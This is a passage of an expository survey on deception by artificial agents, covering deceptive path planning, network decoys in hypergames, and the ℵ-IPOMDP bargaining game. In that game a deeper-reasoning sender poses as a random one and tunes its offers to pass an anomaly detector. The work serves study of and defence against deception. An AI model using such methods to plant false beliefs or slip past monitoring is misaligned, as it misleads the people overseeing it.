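where C(x, y) is the cost of the cheapest route from x to y. The lower the cost difference, the likelier the goal. The result depends only on where she started and where she is now, so a planner who knows that the observer reasons this way can work out his guess for every point on the map before setting out.

If all goals are equally likely at the start, a common way to turn cost differences into probabilities is

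P(g | n) = exp(−costdif(g)/α) / Σ exp(−costdif(g′)/α),

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals g′. The number α expresses how much inefficiency the observer expects. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, derive a closely related rule.

The courier from the first section lives on a grid of streets. She wants to reach the north gate, which is six blocks east and three blocks north of her house. The south gate is nine blocks east and three blocks south, so the shortest routes to the north and south gates are 9 and 12 blocks long. The guard can see her, has no initial view about which gate she wants, and will wait at whichever he thinks is more likely. In this example, α is 1.

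If she starts by walking one block north, she is 8 blocks from the north gate and 13 from the south gate. The cost differences are −1 and +1, and the guard gives the north gate a probability of 0.88. If she instead starts by walking six blocks east, she gets closer to both gates equally and reaches a corner 3 blocks from the north gate and 6 from the south gate. Both cost differences are now −6, so the guard still thinks the gates equally likely, although the south gate is twice as far away. If she then walks one block north, his probability for the north gate rises to 0.88.

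Masters and Sardina call such a corner the *last deceptive point*. After it, the true goal is the likeliest one for the rest of the journey. They also show how close to the true goal r this point can be. Consider a place on a cheapest route between r and a decoy d, at distance β from r, where the two goals have equal cost differences. Then

β − C(s, r) = C(r, d) − β − C(s, d),

which gives

β = [C(r, d) + C(s, r) − C(s, d)] / 2.

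The gates are 9 blocks apart, so β = (9 + 9 − 12)/2 = 3. No route can keep this guard in doubt once the courier is less than three blocks from the north gate. That is good enough for her, because a guard waiting at the south gate when she turns at the corner has nine blocks to cover while she covers three. If there are several decoys, the smallest β sets the limit.

### Hiding the true goal or showing a false one

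Masters and Sardina borrow a distinction from writers on military deception. *Dissimulation* hides the true goal, and *simulation* shows a false one. The courier dissimulates by walking straight east to the corner. To simulate, she has to walk towards the south gate first.

| Route | Blocks walked | Lowest probability the guard gives to the north gate |
|---|---|---|
| East to the corner, then north | 9 | 0.5 |
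| Three blocks south, six east, then north through the corner | 15 | 0.002 |
| To the south gate, back to the corner, then north | 21 | less than 0.00001 |

If the courier walks straight east, the guard watching her is uncertain rather than mistaken, and if he tosses a coin he will choose the right gate half the time. Only the longer routes give him a false belief about her aim. All three routes pass through the same corner, where he works out her destination. Masters and Sardina distinguish "deceiving longer" from "deceiving further". The extra blocks achieve only the first, because they prolong the guard's mistake without bringing the courier any closer to the north gate before it ends.

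The longest route also relies on a weakness in the formula. A guard who uses the formula considers only her current position, so he keeps favouring the south gate even after she has reached it and walked away. Masters and Sardina point out that a human observer would rule out the decoy at once.

On an open grid, the courier can hide her goal without walking any further than she has to, but obstacles can make a longer path necessary. Masters and Sardina compared several ways of planning on 50 problems set on video-game maps. The shortest paths had an average length of 216. Going to a decoy first raised this to 375, but the shortest path that never made the true goal the likeliest before the limit averaged only 249, or 15% more than the shortest path overall. Even the shortest paths were often deceptive by accident, and 40% of them still did not reveal the true goal halfway to the limit.

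These figures are more about geometry than about observers. The automated observer used almost the same formula as the planner, so, as expected, a planner that avoided every revealing point fooled it every time.

In the first study by Savas and colleagues, 320 participants each saw part of one path on a small grid and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. Paths from the new planner, which exaggerated movement towards the decoy, produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as paths from an older method that improves a route by small local changes. The wrong guesses lasted until about halfway along the path.

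The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. The simple rule of heading first for the decoy nearest the true goal failed badly, because that decoy lay on the way and the rule produced the shortest path. The local method made people's first guesses wrong about as often as the new planner did. But when participants also named their second choice, the local method's advantage mostly disappeared, while the new planner usually kept the true goal out of both guesses. The second guess matters if an observer can watch two places at once.

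A deadline can rule out deception. Savas and colleagues planned a drive through Manhattan using real traffic speeds, with an 80% chance of arriving on time. The car detoured towards the decoy when it had 40 minutes, but took a shortest route when it had 30.

The agent has no useful ambiguous route if the goals lie in opposite directions, because every step towards one is a step away from the other. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) gives an example in which the agent heads for a decoy instead, and the observer guesses wrong until almost timestep 30. Masters and Sardina's formula then gives β as the whole distance from the start to the true goal, so the agent has made no progress towards that goal when the deception ends.

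### A network with decoys

The guard decides only where to wait, whereas the defender of a computer network responds to a series of moves by an attacker inside it. Hypergames, which give each player a separate version of the game, suit this kind of conflict.

*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypergame to decide where a defender should put decoys. At level 0, both players see the true game, G₁. At level 1, the attacker sees a different game, G₂, and neither player is aware of the difference, so the hypergame is H₁ = (G₁, G₂). At level 2, the defender is aware of the difference, and the hypergame is H₂ = (H₁, G₂). The defender then plans using both games, while the attacker plans as though G₂ were the only one. Kulkarni and colleagues prefer this to a game with Harsanyi's types because their attacker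 doesn't consider that there might be decoys, rather than just being unsure where they are.

The defender has two kinds of decoy. A *trap* looks like an ordinary step in an attack but doesn't advance the attack, such as a patched security hole that still looks open. A *fake target* looks like something the attacker wants, such as a server full of data.

Consider a small network in which an attacker moves from machine to machine, looking for a database.

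- At the router, the defender sends the attacker's connection to the web server or the mail server.
- From the web server, the attacker can move to the archive or the mail server.
- From the laptop, it can move only to the archive.
- From the archive or the mail server, it can move to the database.

Without decoys, the attacker can reach the database from any of these machines. Suppose the defender replaces the archive with a machine that looks like a second copy of the database but that an attacker can't leave. The table shows who wins from each starting point if the attacker always takes the shortest route to what it thinks is a target.

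| Attacker starts at | No decoy | Attacker knows about the decoy | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | attacker | defender | defender |
| Laptop | attacker | defender | defender |
| Web server | attacker | attacker | defender |
| Router | attacker | attacker | defender |
| Mail server | attacker | attacker | attacker |

The decoy protects the database from an attacker on the laptop even if the attacker knows about it, because there is no other way through. Against an attacker on the web server, it works only if the attacker doesn't know about it. An informed attacker would go round by the mail server, but an uninformed one mistakes the decoy for a database one move away and goes straight there. The defender can therefore also win from the router, by sending the connection to the web server.

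The attacker is wrong about a machine, and then also about the defender's aim. It thinks the defender wants to keep it out of the archive, but the defender is steering it there. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, from any position where the attacker could otherwise force its way to a real target, the defender can stop it only by getting it into a decoy.

In the paper's twelve-position example, the attacker can force a win from ten positions if there are no decoys, including the two real targets. Adding one decoy reduces this to seven, even if the attacker knows where the decoy is. At one of those seven, an attacker that does not know moves into the decoy instead of towards a real target.

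In the small network, a trap would help the defender less than a fake target. If the archive looked like an ordinary machine, an attacker on the web server would think the database was two moves away by either route, and might go through the mail server. The defender could then be sure of winning only against an attacker on the archive or the laptop. Kulkarni and colleagues show that against attackers that take the shortest route, fake targets are at least as useful as traps and sometimes better.

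Finding the best places for many decoys means comparing a huge number of combinations, so the paper's algorithm adds decoys one at a time, putting each where it gives the defender the most new winning positions. Under certain conditions on how the decoys' benefits combine, the result is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as good as the best possible placement.

### Moves that would give the game away

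The defender's plan depends on stealth, so its moves must not look strange to the attacker. Hypergame theorists use *subjective rationalisability* to decide which moves would look strange. A strategy is subjectively rationalisable for a player if, in the game as that player sees it, the strategy is a best response to something the player thinks a sensible opponent might do.

In games where one side wins and the other loses, this becomes a simple test. A player who can force a win should not give up that ability, while a player who has already lost may make any move. The stealth condition requires the informed agent's moves to pass this test in the mistaken agent's version of the game, until the informed agent is sure to win even if the other finds out.

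In the decoy game, the defender can meet the condition without giving anything up. The defender needs decoys only in positions where the attacker could otherwise win. The attacker also thinks it is winning there, so any move by the defender looks like the move of a player who has already lost. This may be too generous to the defender, because a human attacker might wonder why a defender would send a connection to a server right next to what looks like a database.

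In many hypergame papers, a player's original mistake is about the labels of states, such as which machines are targets, or about which actions are available and what they do. Any mistake about the other player's objective follows from that. *Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) also describes player 2's mistake as one about labels, but the only label in its example marks the place that player 1 wants to reach. In effect, player 2 is wrong about player 1's objective, and the stealth condition starts to matter.

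The graph has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Player 1 needs to reach state 5. Player 2 wants to stop him but thinks he needs to reach state 2. The most important states are 3, where player 1 can move to 2 or 4, and 4, where player 2 can move to 3 or 5.

If player 2 knew player 1's true goal, she would move from state 4 to state 3, and he could force a win only from states 5, 6 and 7. Because she thinks he wants state 2, she believes that moving to 3 would lose the game. She moves to 5 instead, so he can also win from state 4.

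It doesn't add state 3. From there, player 1 could move to 4 and wait for player 2 to send him to 5, but he would have passed up state 2, which she thinks is his goal, when it was one move away. She would realise her mistake and send him back to 3. To remain stealthy he has to go to 2, which is no use to him.

When the mistake is about the objective, an informed agent may therefore have to pursue a goal that isn't its own or stop being stealthy. The courier has the same problem if she reaches the south gate and keeps walking. The mistaken agent also has to discover its error differently. An attacker that suspects a database is fake can examine its contents, but if player 2 knows the whole graph and is wrong only about what player 1 wants, exploring won't help her and she has to learn from his moves.

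### When the planner is wrong about the observer

All these plans depend on the informed agent knowing what the other believes and how it reasons. Masters and Sardina assume a rational observer who does not expect deception, an assumption they consider reasonable for a first encounter. Savas and colleagues assume that the planner knows α and the observer's idea of what a journey costs, and leave the effect of errors in this knowledge to future work. In both hypergame papers, the deceiver knows the other player's version of the game exactly.

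The courier can lose a lot by getting α wrong. On the 15-block route, which starts with a feint to the south, a guard with α = 1 gives the north gate a probability of only 0.002. A guard with α = 10, who tolerates much more wandering, gives it 0.35. He still chooses the south gate, but he would have chosen the north gate if he had begun two-thirds sure of it. Savas and colleagues find that when the observer expects almost random movement, deception gains nothing and their planner takes the shortest path.

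The feint is riskier if the guard may be suspicious. Suppose he believes it with probability p, and otherwise treats it as a trick and goes to the north gate. With the first section's payoffs of 1 for escaping and −1 for being caught, the feint has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, minus a penalty for the six extra blocks. If the penalty is 0.05 per block, the total is 2p − 1.3. If the courier walks straight east, either kind of guard picks a gate by coin toss, so her expected payoff is 0. The feint is therefore better only if p is above 0.65. A courier who knows little about the guard does better to hide her goal than to show a false one.

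People may well suspect a decoy, since the trick is familiar. Masters and Sardina describe an earlier study by Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson, who asked people to draw a path without giving away where it was going. The researchers identified 38 strategies, one of which was to head straight for a decoy.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents two planners meant to depend less on a particular observer. The first keeps several goals plausible for as long as possible, and the second mixes useful moves with irrational ones. The paper describes both as having no explicit model of the observer, though the first still uses the probabilities an observer might assign to each goal. The second planner was more deceptive, but some of its paths were over four times as long as the shortest path.

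Liu and colleagues then showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random. They tended to favour a wrong destination when the agent was taking an honest, direct route, perhaps because they suspected a feint. Both deceptive planners still misled them on average after three-quarters of the path, by which time an automated observer had identified the true goal. Everyone received the warning, so the study can't show whether it improved or worsened their guesses.

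In the network, the defender also has to know how the attacker chooses among moves that look equally successful. An attacker on the web server that doesn't care how long the attack takes may go through the mail server and find the real database. Kulkarni and colleagues find that decoys generally help defenders more against attackers that take the shortest route than against ones that choose at random.

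In *Deceptive Labeling*, random choices help the deceiver instead. At state 1, player 2 can move to 0 or 4, and thinks both are safe. If she moves to 0, play can return to 1, where she has to choose again. She will eventually pick 4, so player 1 wins with probability one from states 0 and 1 as well. An attacker who reaches the real database has won, but player 2 only postpones her mistake by moving to 0.

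Neither hypergame paper models what happens after the mistaken player finds out, so neither shows how well a deception would work a second time. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this for routes. An agent makes 400 journeys on a grid with five candidate goals. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest routes. It sees 40% to 60% of each journey before guessing the goal, and is then given the full route and the true goal.

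Liu and colleagues' ambiguous planner did well at first but became less deceptive as the observer got used to its routes. A planner that adjusted after every journey also fell behind, because each adjustment suited the observer as it was before it learned from the latest journey. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second kind of adjustment, made every two journeys, that accounts for how the observer is likely to learn. Throughout the 400 journeys, their planner kept the observer's probability for the true goal lower than the other planners did, though its routes were slightly longer.

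In another test, pirates chased the agent towards the goal the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught the agent more often with every planner, though the increase was slowest with the new one. However, after each journey the new planner received the exact probability the observer had given to each goal, which is help a real deceiver would rarely get.

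## The ultimatum game: a self-interested sender that passes for a random one

The guard, the network attacker and the German command were each wrong about what their opponent wanted. An agent can also mistake an opponent with a clear aim for one that has none. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulate a bargaining game in which a self-interested player gains by passing for one that makes offers at random. They then give the other player a way to notice that it has misjudged its opponent, even though it can't work out what kind of player it is facing.

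### Another agent as part of the unknown state

The abbreviation in the title stands for *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*. The ordinary version, a POMDP, is a standard model of a single agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

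In a common example, a player stands in front of two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The player can also listen for the tiger, which has a payoff of −1, and hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. A player with only one move left should open a door only if at least 90% sure that it hides the prize, because at 90% the expected payoff from opening it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as from listening.

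Now suppose a second player also listens and opens doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. In an ordinary POMDP, the first player can only treat the second as noise, for instance by assuming a fixed chance that the tiger will move. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) makes the second player part of the unknown state. Each state is a pair (s, m), where s describes the physical surroundings and m is a model of the other agent. If the first player hears a door creak, that is evidence of what the second player has just done, and therefore of what it believes.

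Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the very simple ones of these models *subintentional*. One gives every action the same probability, and another is a machine with a fixed set of internal states. *Intentional* models describe the other agent as rational and give it a type in Harsanyi's sense.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can directly see or alter another's model. An agent can therefore change what another believes about it only by doing something the other will observe.

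In practice, the layers of belief have to stop at a finite depth. If an agent considers ten models at each of three levels, it has to solve about a thousand ordinary POMDPs. Stopping also means that no agent in this framework can model others as more sophisticated than itself, as Gmytrasiewicz (2020) points out in *How to Do Things with Words*. A complete model of an opponent that simulates the agent would have to contain a complete model of the agent, which would have to contain the model of the opponent, and so on.

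### The belief update at each depth

Alon and colleagues measure depth on the DoM scale, which starts at −1. In each round t of their game, a sender makes an offer oₜ and a receiver gives a response rₜ, either accepting or rejecting it. Each player has a *persona*, which covers its preferences and other fixed traits. A player's type consists of its persona and its beliefs.

A DoM(−1) sender has no beliefs about the receiver. Its offer depends only on its persona ψ and on what has happened so far, such as whether the receiver accepted the last offer:

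P(oₜ | ψ, rₜ₋₁).

A DoM(0) receiver assumes that it faces a sender of this kind and tries to work out which one. After each offer, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

bₜ(ψ) ∝ P(oₜ | ψ, rₜ₋₁) × bₜ₋₁(ψ).

The sign ∝ means that the receiver then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A DoM(1) sender assumes that it faces a DoM(0) receiver. It has a belief c about the receiver's persona φ and about the receiver's belief. For a receiver whose belief moves from b to b′ after an offer, the update is

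cₜ(φ, b′) ∝ P(rₜ | φ, b, oₜ) × P(b′ | b, oₜ) × cₜ₋₁(φ, b).

The factor P(rₜ | φ, b, oₜ) measures how well a persona and belief explain the receiver's response. The factor P(b′ | b, oₜ) describes how the offer changes the receiver's belief. The sender can predict this change by simulating the receiver's update, so it can choose an offer partly for the belief it will produce.

### Twelve rounds of offers

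In each of twelve rounds, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the unit as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The DoM(0) receiver knows of three possible senders. The random sender makes each of the eleven offers with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. The other two want to keep as much as they can, and value an accepted offer o at 1 − o − ψ, where the threshold ψ is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gains nothing by giving away half or more. Both threshold senders think only about the current round, but they narrow their range of offers after each response. After an acceptance they never offer more than the amount just accepted, and after a rejection they offer more than the amount just refused.

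The receiver does well against an ordinary threshold sender. The sender's low first offer reveals its type, and the receiver keeps rejecting offers to push them higher. The receiver stops when the sender won't offer more or when too few rounds remain to make another rejection worthwhile. Rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't raise the next one, which will also be random, so the receiver's best response is to accept every offer.

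A DoM(1) sender has the same preferences as a threshold sender but can foresee the rejections. It would much rather face a receiver that accepts everything, so it wants to look random. If it succeeds, the situation fits the basic structure. The sender wants to keep as much as possible, the receiver thinks the sender wants nothing in particular, and the sender knows this. The receiver gives no weight to the possibility that a sender is exploiting its mistake, because none of the three kinds of sender it knows of does this.

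### What a generous opening does

In the simulations, the DoM(1) sender opens with a relatively high offer and then cuts its offers sharply. We can use the paper's rules to calculate how an opening offer changes the receiver's belief, but the paper does not report the numbers in this example.

Threshold senders choose by a *softmax* rule, which makes better options more likely but leaves some chance of worse ones. With the paper's temperature of 0.1, the probability of an offer o is proportional to exp[(1 − o − ψ)/0.1]. The threshold takes the same amount off the value of every offer, so it cancels out, and both threshold senders open in the same way:

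P(o) = exp(−10o) / Σ exp(−10o′),

where the sum runs over the offers 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An opening offer of 0.5 has probability 0.0067/0.582, or about 0.0116. A random sender makes the same offer with probability 1/11, or about 0.0909.

If the receiver starts by thinking the three senders equally likely, its belief that the sender is random after an offer of 0.5 is

0.0909 / (0.0909 + 0.0116 + 0.0116) ≈ 0.80.

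| Opening offer | Probability from the random sender | Probability from either threshold sender | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.632 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.97 |

Alon and colleagues explain the next step by saying that the deceiver can cut its offers without detection because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. They are right about the random sender, but under Bayes' rule the receiver's belief also depends on how likely the other types are to make the same offers. Suppose the receiver accepts 0.5 and the sender then offers 0.1. A threshold sender would do this with probability 0.64 and a random one still with probability 0.09, so the receiver's belief that the sender is random falls from 0.80 to 0.36.

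The sender can make the receiver certain again that it is random by doing something a threshold sender never does. If the receiver accepts 0.1 and the next offer is 0.2, the receiver's belief that the sender is random jumps to 1, because both threshold senders would have offered 0.1 or less. Lowering an offer after a rejection has the same effect. Once the receiver gives the threshold senders zero probability, Bayes' rule can never increase it, so the sender can then offer as little as it likes without raising suspicion.

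The disguise therefore depends on how strictly the receiver models the threshold senders. If the receiver allowed for occasional mistakes by these senders, it would never rule them out completely, and a long run of low offers would gradually expose the sender.

### How low the offers go

The sender doesn't cut its offers to zero, because the receiver also chooses by a softmax rule and sometimes rejects an offer it should accept. Once the receiver is certain that the sender is random, accepting an offer o is worth o more than rejecting it, so the receiver accepts with probability 1/[1 + exp(−10o)]. The sender's best offer can again be calculated from this probability and the stated rules.

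| Offer | Chance that the receiver accepts | Expected value to a sender with threshold 0.1 | Expected value to a sender with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

A sender with a threshold of 0.1 does best by offering 0.2, while one with a threshold of 0.5 does best by offering 0.1. The sender with the higher threshold has less to gain from each accepted offer, so it is more willing to risk rejection.

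The simulations show a difference in the same direction. Alon and colleagues report that a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more. The receiver does not change its behaviour during the twelve rounds and believes throughout that the sender is random. Because a random sender would offer half on average, the receiver keeps expecting better offers than it gets.

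The sender gives something up early to create a false belief and then profits from it. The same group also found this pattern in a study of buyers and sellers. The hostile senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment behaved similarly, telling the truth until the period that mattered. But the receivers in that experiment had not taken the timing into account, whereas this receiver updates its beliefs correctly but cannot represent the sender it is facing.

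### Four conditions for a deceptive policy

Alon and colleagues use the game to illustrate a definition. A policy is deceptive if it meets four conditions, which they call axioms.

1. *Incentive compatibility*: the policy gives the deceiver at least as high an expected payoff as any other policy.
2. *Epistemic manipulation*: for some stretch of the game, the victim thinks a false type at least as likely as the deceiver's true one.
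3. *Behavioural causality*: the false belief leads the victim to act in a way that is worse for itself and better for the deceiver.
4. *Cognitive dominance*: the deceiver has a greater depth of mentalising than the victim.

An exact test of the condition on behaviour would compare the victim's reward with what it would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to see through the trick. The victim can't make that comparison, so the paper estimates it by taking the reward the victim received minus the reward it expected.

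Because of the incentive condition, this definition does not count a sender's policy as deceptive if the sender loses money by planting a false belief, though most people would say that the sender had deceived the receiver.

A DoM(0) receiver gives zero probability to every DoM(1) sender, honest or not, because it can't represent them. If "type" included the sender's beliefs, any deeper agent would meet the condition on beliefs just by being deeper. Alon and colleagues therefore also state the condition for the persona alone. The receiver in the game is wrong about the persona, since it thinks the sender has no preferences.

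They even count the DoM(0) receiver as a deceiver when it rejects a threshold sender's offers in order to get better ones. This stretches the definition too far, because the receiver is only bargaining. A DoM(−1) sender has no beliefs about the receiver, so the receiver can't give it a false one.

### Can equals deceive each other?

The condition on depth is the hardest to accept. The preprint, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), did not treat depth as a separate condition. It required a deceptive policy to benefit the deceiver, give the victim a false belief and change the victim's behaviour, and it used greater depth to explain how the deceiver avoided detection.

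The published paper gives poker as a standard example of deception in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Private information is enough to make this deception possible. Two poker players of equal skill can bluff each other because neither can see the other's cards. Private information is also enough in Ward and colleagues' war game, where a weak defender deceives an attacker who understands the defender's strategy perfectly.

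In the ultimatum game, too, a disguised sender can deceive a receiver that understands the trick. Suppose such a receiver has just been offered 0.1, still thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is random, and has three more rounds to play. Suppose also that rejecting this offer would make a disguised sender add 0.1 to each of the remaining offers. The expected gain from rejecting is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 the receiver would give up, so it accepts, whether or not the sender is disguised.

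An agent can also out-think another by planning further ahead. Gmytrasiewicz mentions how far ahead an agent plans alongside how many layers it can represent. A sender that plans for twelve rounds could exploit an agent that plans for two, even if both have the same depth.

The DoM(0) receiver doesn't need more depth to recognise this particular trick. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's subintentional models include machines with a fixed set of internal states, and the receiver could add to its list a machine that offers 0.5 first and then 0.1 each time the receiver accepts. Suppose it initially gave this machine a probability of 1% and the random sender 99%. After the offers 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the odds would be 11³ × 0.01/0.99, or about 13 to 1, in favour of the machine. But a sender that could simulate the new receiver would look for a pattern still missing from the list. Greater depth gives the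 deceiver a lasting advantage because it can respond each time the receiver extends its list.

The depth condition makes more sense as a description of the paper's own model. Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver knows every type below it and starts with sensible beliefs about them, so only deception can lead it into error. If ignorance, bad priors and short planning horizons are all ruled out, depth is the main advantage a deceiver can still have over its victim. Outside the model, any of those weaknesses in the victim can also give the deceiver an advantage.

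### Noticing that no known type fits

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the receiver's list with each other. It can't reveal that all of them are wrong, because their probabilities always add up to 1, however badly each type explains the offers. Alon and colleagues add a separate check, the *ℵ-mechanism* (named after the Hebrew letter aleph), which tests whether each type would plausibly produce behaviour like the sender's. They compare this to the guards of an ant colony noticing that a parasite that looks like an ant eats but never works, even though they may not know what it is.

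One of the mechanism's two parts, the typicality test, detects offers that are too regular or too irregular for a given type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. A sequence that repeats the same offer compresses more than a varied one. The receiver then compresses the real sequence and checks whether the result falls between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated results. With δ = 0.1, it must fall within the middle 80%.

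The reward check applies the same idea to the receiver's earnings. The receiver simulates how much it would have earned so far from a sender of each type, and checks that its real total falls between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. Higher values of δ and ω therefore make the tests stricter. (The paper describes a small ω as strict in one place, but its algorithm works the other way round.)

To see how much this limits the deceiver, suppose the receiver accepts every offer. A sender that offers 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 has given the receiver 0.7 in three rounds. A random sender would give 0.7 or less only 9% of the time, so with ω = 0.1 the disguise fails in the third round. To pass after all twelve rounds, the sender must give away at least about 4.6 units in total, compared with an average of 6 for a random sender. With ω = 0.3, the minimum rises to about 5.4.

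If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender and rejects every further offer, so both get nothing. Alon and colleagues describe the receiver as committed to "cut off its nose to spite both faces". Game theorists call this policy a *grim trigger*.

The threat works because the sender reasons more deeply than the receiver. Although the receiver doesn't understand the sender, the sender can simulate the receiver, including its tests, and predict which offers would trigger the punishment. A sender that couldn't predict this would keep making low offers, and both players would lose.

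### Gains, false alarms and better disguises

Alon and colleagues tried five values of δ and five of ω. They ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times with different random seeds, although the caption to the results gives 20 simulations. They assume that, without the defence, the receiver earns 0.1 per round from a disguised sender.

Against a disguised sender with a threshold of 0.1, most settings raised the receiver's average payoff, but some cut it by more than half. The best setting, with low values of both parameters, doubled it. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver's average payoff exceeded 0.1 only when both parameters were 0.1. At every other setting, the sender soon triggered the punishment because the offers needed to stay hidden were not worth making.

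The paper emphasises that the defence makes outcomes more equal. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But the receiver can end up worse off even when the gap shrinks. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.5, most settings made the receiver poorer and the sender much poorer. The receiver's loss within a single game may be worthwhile if it persuades such senders to stay away.

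The receiver also loses when the sender really is random. Even loose settings reduced its average payoff from the expected 0.5 to about 0.4, and strict settings reduced it much further. With both parameters at 0.1, the probability of wrongly punishing a random sender stayed below one half. At strict settings, it was close to one.

Such high rates are not surprising. A test that accepts the middle 80% of sequences rejects up to a fifth of genuine ones in any round. The receiver applies two tests after each of twelve offers and never reconsiders a type it has rejected. A random sender also can't adapt to pass the tests, because it ignores the receiver's rejections.

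The defence gains the receiver at best about 0.1 per round against a disguised sender and loses it about 0.1 per round against a random one. It is therefore worth having only if roughly half or more of the senders that look random are disguised. If most of them are in fact random, a receiver that accepts being cheated occasionally will earn more.

Players who reason more deeply can still raise false alarms. Alon et al. (2023), in *Between prudence and paranoia*, simulated the same game with players of different depths and found that very deep reasoning could lead to paranoia-like behaviour towards partners who played at random.

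Alon and colleagues let the sender know exactly how the tests work. It still pretends to be random, but it varies its offers so that they don't compress too well, and adds enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within bounds. It continues until staying hidden would require offers that no longer benefit it, and then triggers the punishment. In one example with δ = 0.3, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 reached this point after six rounds. Overall, the reward check detected the sender first more often than the typicality test did.

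The defence thus leads the deceiver to disguise itself better, and the receiver never finds out what the sender really wants. But the better disguise also makes the deception less profitable. A sender that matched a random one perfectly would fail the tests only as often as a random sender does, and its offers would average half the money, a fair share for the receiver. The deceiver can gain more when the receiver tolerates more variation. In the simple case above, it can gain about 1.4 units over twelve rounds with ω = 0.1 and 0.6 with ω = 0.3, but the stricter setting of 0.3 produces more false alarms.

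An unusually generous sender can also set off the alarm, because the reward check has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Alon and colleagues note that the receiver could ignore good surprises, but that early generosity may be part of a trick. They also note that the receiver may react to an error in its model as if it were deception. They suggest that similar checks could help detect manipulation by language models. However, they tested the mechanism only on simulated agents in two small games, where the receiver had an exact model of every honest type.

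The other game is zero-sum and also lasts twelve rounds. Chance selects one of two payoff tables. The row player may know which one it is, and the column player has to guess from the row player's moves. Neither sees any payoffs until the end. If a DoM(1) row player knows the table, it opens with a move typical of the other table. A DoM(0) column player then picks a column that would lose it nothing under the table it thinks is in play, but loses it 4 points under the real table. The row player finishes ahead by 7 points on average.

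A DoM(2) column player sees through the bluff and gains 2 per round from it. The row player is now the mistaken agent. It can't represent an opponent that has seen through its bluff, so it attributes the surprising moves to chance and keeps bluffing. With the ℵ-mechanism, the row player notices that the column player's moves occur with the wrong frequencies for a DoM(0) opponent. It can't use the reward check because the payoffs are hidden.

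The row player can't refuse to play here, so it switches to the move with the best worst case, which is also the move an honest row player would make. The column player can then do no better than choose the column that gives both of them 0. Unlike in the ultimatum game, the row player has a safe move, so it can stop the exploitation without hurting itself.

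## Buyer and seller: hidden preferences, distrust and misplaced suspicion

The disguised sender in the ultimatum game gained by seeming to want nothing in particular. A shopper can rarely do that, but she can hide which item she wants most. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulate a single three-stage encounter between a buyer and a seller.

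1. The buyer stands between an apple and an orange, walks to one of them and eats it. It gains r − d, where r is what the fruit is worth to it and d is the distance.
2. The seller has seen the choice and knows the distances, but not the buyer's tastes. It sets a price m for each fruit.
3. The buyer has to buy one fruit and gains r − m. The seller gets m.

The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices, so a seller that charges more for the apple must charge less for the orange. A buyer that values the apple at r and finds it priced at m gains r − m by buying the apple or m − r by buying the orange. It takes the better option, so its gain in the last stage is |r − m|, the size of the seller's pricing error.

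### Four levels of buyer and seller

The simulated buyers choose with some randomness. The numbers below come from a simplified version without that randomness, in which the apple is one step away and the orange is nine steps away. The seller initially thinks every value of the apple from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

A naive DoM(−1) buyer treats each stage separately and takes the apple if it is worth more than 1. A DoM(0) seller knows this. If the buyer walks nine steps for the orange, the seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges 9. If the buyer takes the apple, the seller learns only that the apple is worth more than 1. The seller's expected income at an apple price of m is then (10 − m)(2m − 1)/9, which is highest at m = 5.25, so the orange costs 4.75.

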